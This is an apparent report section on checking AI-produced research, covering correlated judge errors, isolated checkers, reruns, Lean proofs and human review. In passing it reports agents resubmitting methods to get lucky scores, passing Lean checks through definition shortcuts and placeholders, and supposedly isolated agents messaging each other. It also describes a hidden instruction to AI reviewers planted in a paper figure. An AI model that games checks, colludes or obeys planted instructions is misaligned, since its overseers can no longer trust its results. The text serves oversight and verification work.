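*Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking on difficult mathematics, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the fewest errors in its own answers. This need not reflect favouritism, because GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's answers, fewer than in its own. Some mistakes are harder to see, and stronger models make more of them. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, marked nearly everything correct.

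Models from different suppliers can also make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one system won by a statistically significant margin when the researchers treated the judges as independent, but not when they accounted for shared errors.

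Even a different type of model can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised models built to score work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model. Some of these errors may be disputes over how to read the criteria rather than effects of shared training, and the data can't separate the two. But Kim and colleagues found that errors were substantially more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture. It therefore makes sense to look first for a checker from a different developer, but the principal still has to test the candidate on claims that fooled the copies.

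### Fixing the claim and keeping the checkers apart

Checking should begin before the result exists. In the alignment experiments by Chen and colleagues, each agent wrote a description of its method, and the system froze it before returning any score so that the agent could not revise it to fit the result. A separate program scored the methods, and one of the tests stayed hidden from the agents. The researchers also monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4% for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

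Zhou and colleagues' retests showed that honest agents produce lucky scores too. Chen and colleagues' best score was the highest of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random noise, the winner would appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. The principal should therefore rely on the score from a rerun on fresh data.

The checker should receive the claim, the data and the code, but not the finder's account of why the result is right, because a persuasive account can mislead even an honest checker. Gusev and Bernal Neira required an agent with no memory of the work to review every result, and had one company's models check work done with another's. Text can also be written to manipulate a checker. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched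 the colour of the graph.

A proof is itself reasoning, so the checker has to read it. The principal can still withhold the log and the finder's confidence, and ask a second checker to attempt the theorem from the statement alone. Giving a checker a reference proof can also mislead it. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and experts confirmed 26. The other three were false alarms because the judge had compared the proofs with a longer human proof that covered a case the question didn't ask about.

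A fresh copy has no memory of the finder's reasoning, but it has the same training and may make the same mistake. Isolation between copies can also fail. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents supposed to be isolated during an OpenAI test had been exchanging messages. Before counting two verdicts as separate, a principal should check the system's records for contact between the checkers rather than rely on having told them to work alone.

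### Rerunning the work from raw data

A checker that starts from the finder's cleaned data inherits any errors made in cleaning it. To test the claimed saving in training costs, the checker should rebuild the comparison from the original records and train with the old and new data on the same processors. That would expose the error described in the previous section, where every copy overlooked that the new runs used cheaper processors.

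When copies rerun an experiment, they may skip the same step. The four agents in Zhou and colleagues' training campaign caught problems with the format, length and difficulty of their data, but rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct. The principal should explicitly ask for checks that the copies are likely to skip, or have somebody else do them.

Research agents have an uneven record at replication. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test from early 2025 in which the best agent scored 27% and humans scored 41% at replicating the same subset of machine-learning papers. In a 2026 test, no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish. But scores have risen quickly on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published results. On its hardest tasks, the top score in 2024 was 21%, and a late-2025 model scored 78%.

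An agent's failure to replicate a result is therefore weak evidence against it, because the agent may be at fault. A specific objection is more useful because a person can examine it. One agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. In another study, automated checkers with access to the execution logs detected nearly all the failures planted by researchers, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. A successful rerun shows that the calculation works, but somebody still has to check whether it measures what it is claimed to measure.

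### Formal tests and their limits

A formal test can provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. In mathematics the usual tool is Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If a proof passes and uses no unproved assumptions, the formal statement it proves is true unless Lean's small checking program has a bug.

However, the formal statement may not be the one the principal wanted. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in one swarm of research agents, 34 of 71 tasks passed Lean's check through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had accepted, because those proofs contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, which exposes the placeholder but not the shortcut in the definition.

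People make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people had translated into Lean and reviewed. An audit by a Claude model, then a GPT model, then Claude again found mistakes in 11 of them. This fits the case for using different checkers, although the audit doesn't show how much each model contributed.

Even a correct formal proof may not support the written argument beside it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the expression wrongly. They asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the right factors. The Lean check therefore passed even though the written argument was wrong.

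Bastounis and colleagues found a related mismatch in OpenAI's announced solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. At one step the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

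A principal who needs only the theorem may not mind flaws in the written proof, but she should if the next project borrows a step from it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and the next day it withdrew three. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. Results that many others build on should therefore be checked first.

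*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) proposes labelling each result with the scrutiny it has had. At the lowest level, only the computer has checked the proof. At the second, the statements are set apart so that others can audit them. At the third, a named expert has audited them, and at the highest, somebody has also argued in print that the formal and informal versions match. The paper also proposes reporting the number of problems attempted and abandoned, which helps readers decide how much to believe a result before checking it. OpenAI's manuscripts, for example, came from roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

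Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. The laboratory's best substitute is an experiment that the copies can't edit or see in advance, such as training a model of a new size on the proposed data and measuring it on a hidden test.

### What people should read

Human attention is the scarcest resource in this procedure. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, produced material for 45 potential papers in a few weeks. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months, and they found no major scientific error in what they had checked. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos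 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the whole release had a Lean proof.

A random sample can show how often the automatic checks miss something, which reading only the flagged cases cannot, but it has to be fairly large. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, experts examined 18 of 371 proofs that the AI judge had classed as valid but different from the human version. Even finding no errors in 18 proofs would be compatible with an error rate of 15% in the rest.

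Readers should also spend some of their time on the hardest step of each important claim. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes 39 AI solutions to ten research-level problems, each graded by at least two expert referees. The solutions were often meticulous in the routine parts but glossed over the difficult ones, sometimes by citing papers that didn't contain the result. A reader who samples lines at random would mostly see the careful parts.

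Human reviewers also miss errors. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in a manuscript. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in a main result. They caution that the assessments varied in depth and covered several dependencies only partly.

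### Buying a different check before another copy

How much checking a claim deserves depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a bad data method would do the laboratory four times as much harm as a good one would do it good. The laboratory should then adopt the method only if it is more than 80% confident that the method works. In the worked example, unanimous passes from copies can't justify adoption, because they never raise that confidence above 79%. Passes from a copy and an independent system can, because they raise it to 90%. Passes from a copy and a system with half the same blind spot are also enough, since they raise it to 84%.

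These figures also show how much a second checker is worth. If the laboratory adopts the method only when both the copy and the independent system pass it, the average gain is 13% of what a good method would save, before the cost of checking. With the half-overlapping system, the gain is about 6%. A third or fourth copy adds nothing to the decision, so the laboratory should first spend the money on another model family, a hidden experiment or an expert's time.

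If the copy passes the claim but the independent system rejects it, the principal's belief in the claim falls to 19%, below where it started. She needn't abandon the claim at once, because a true claim will get this split result 9% of the time. She should ask the system which exact step it rejects and send only that step to a person.
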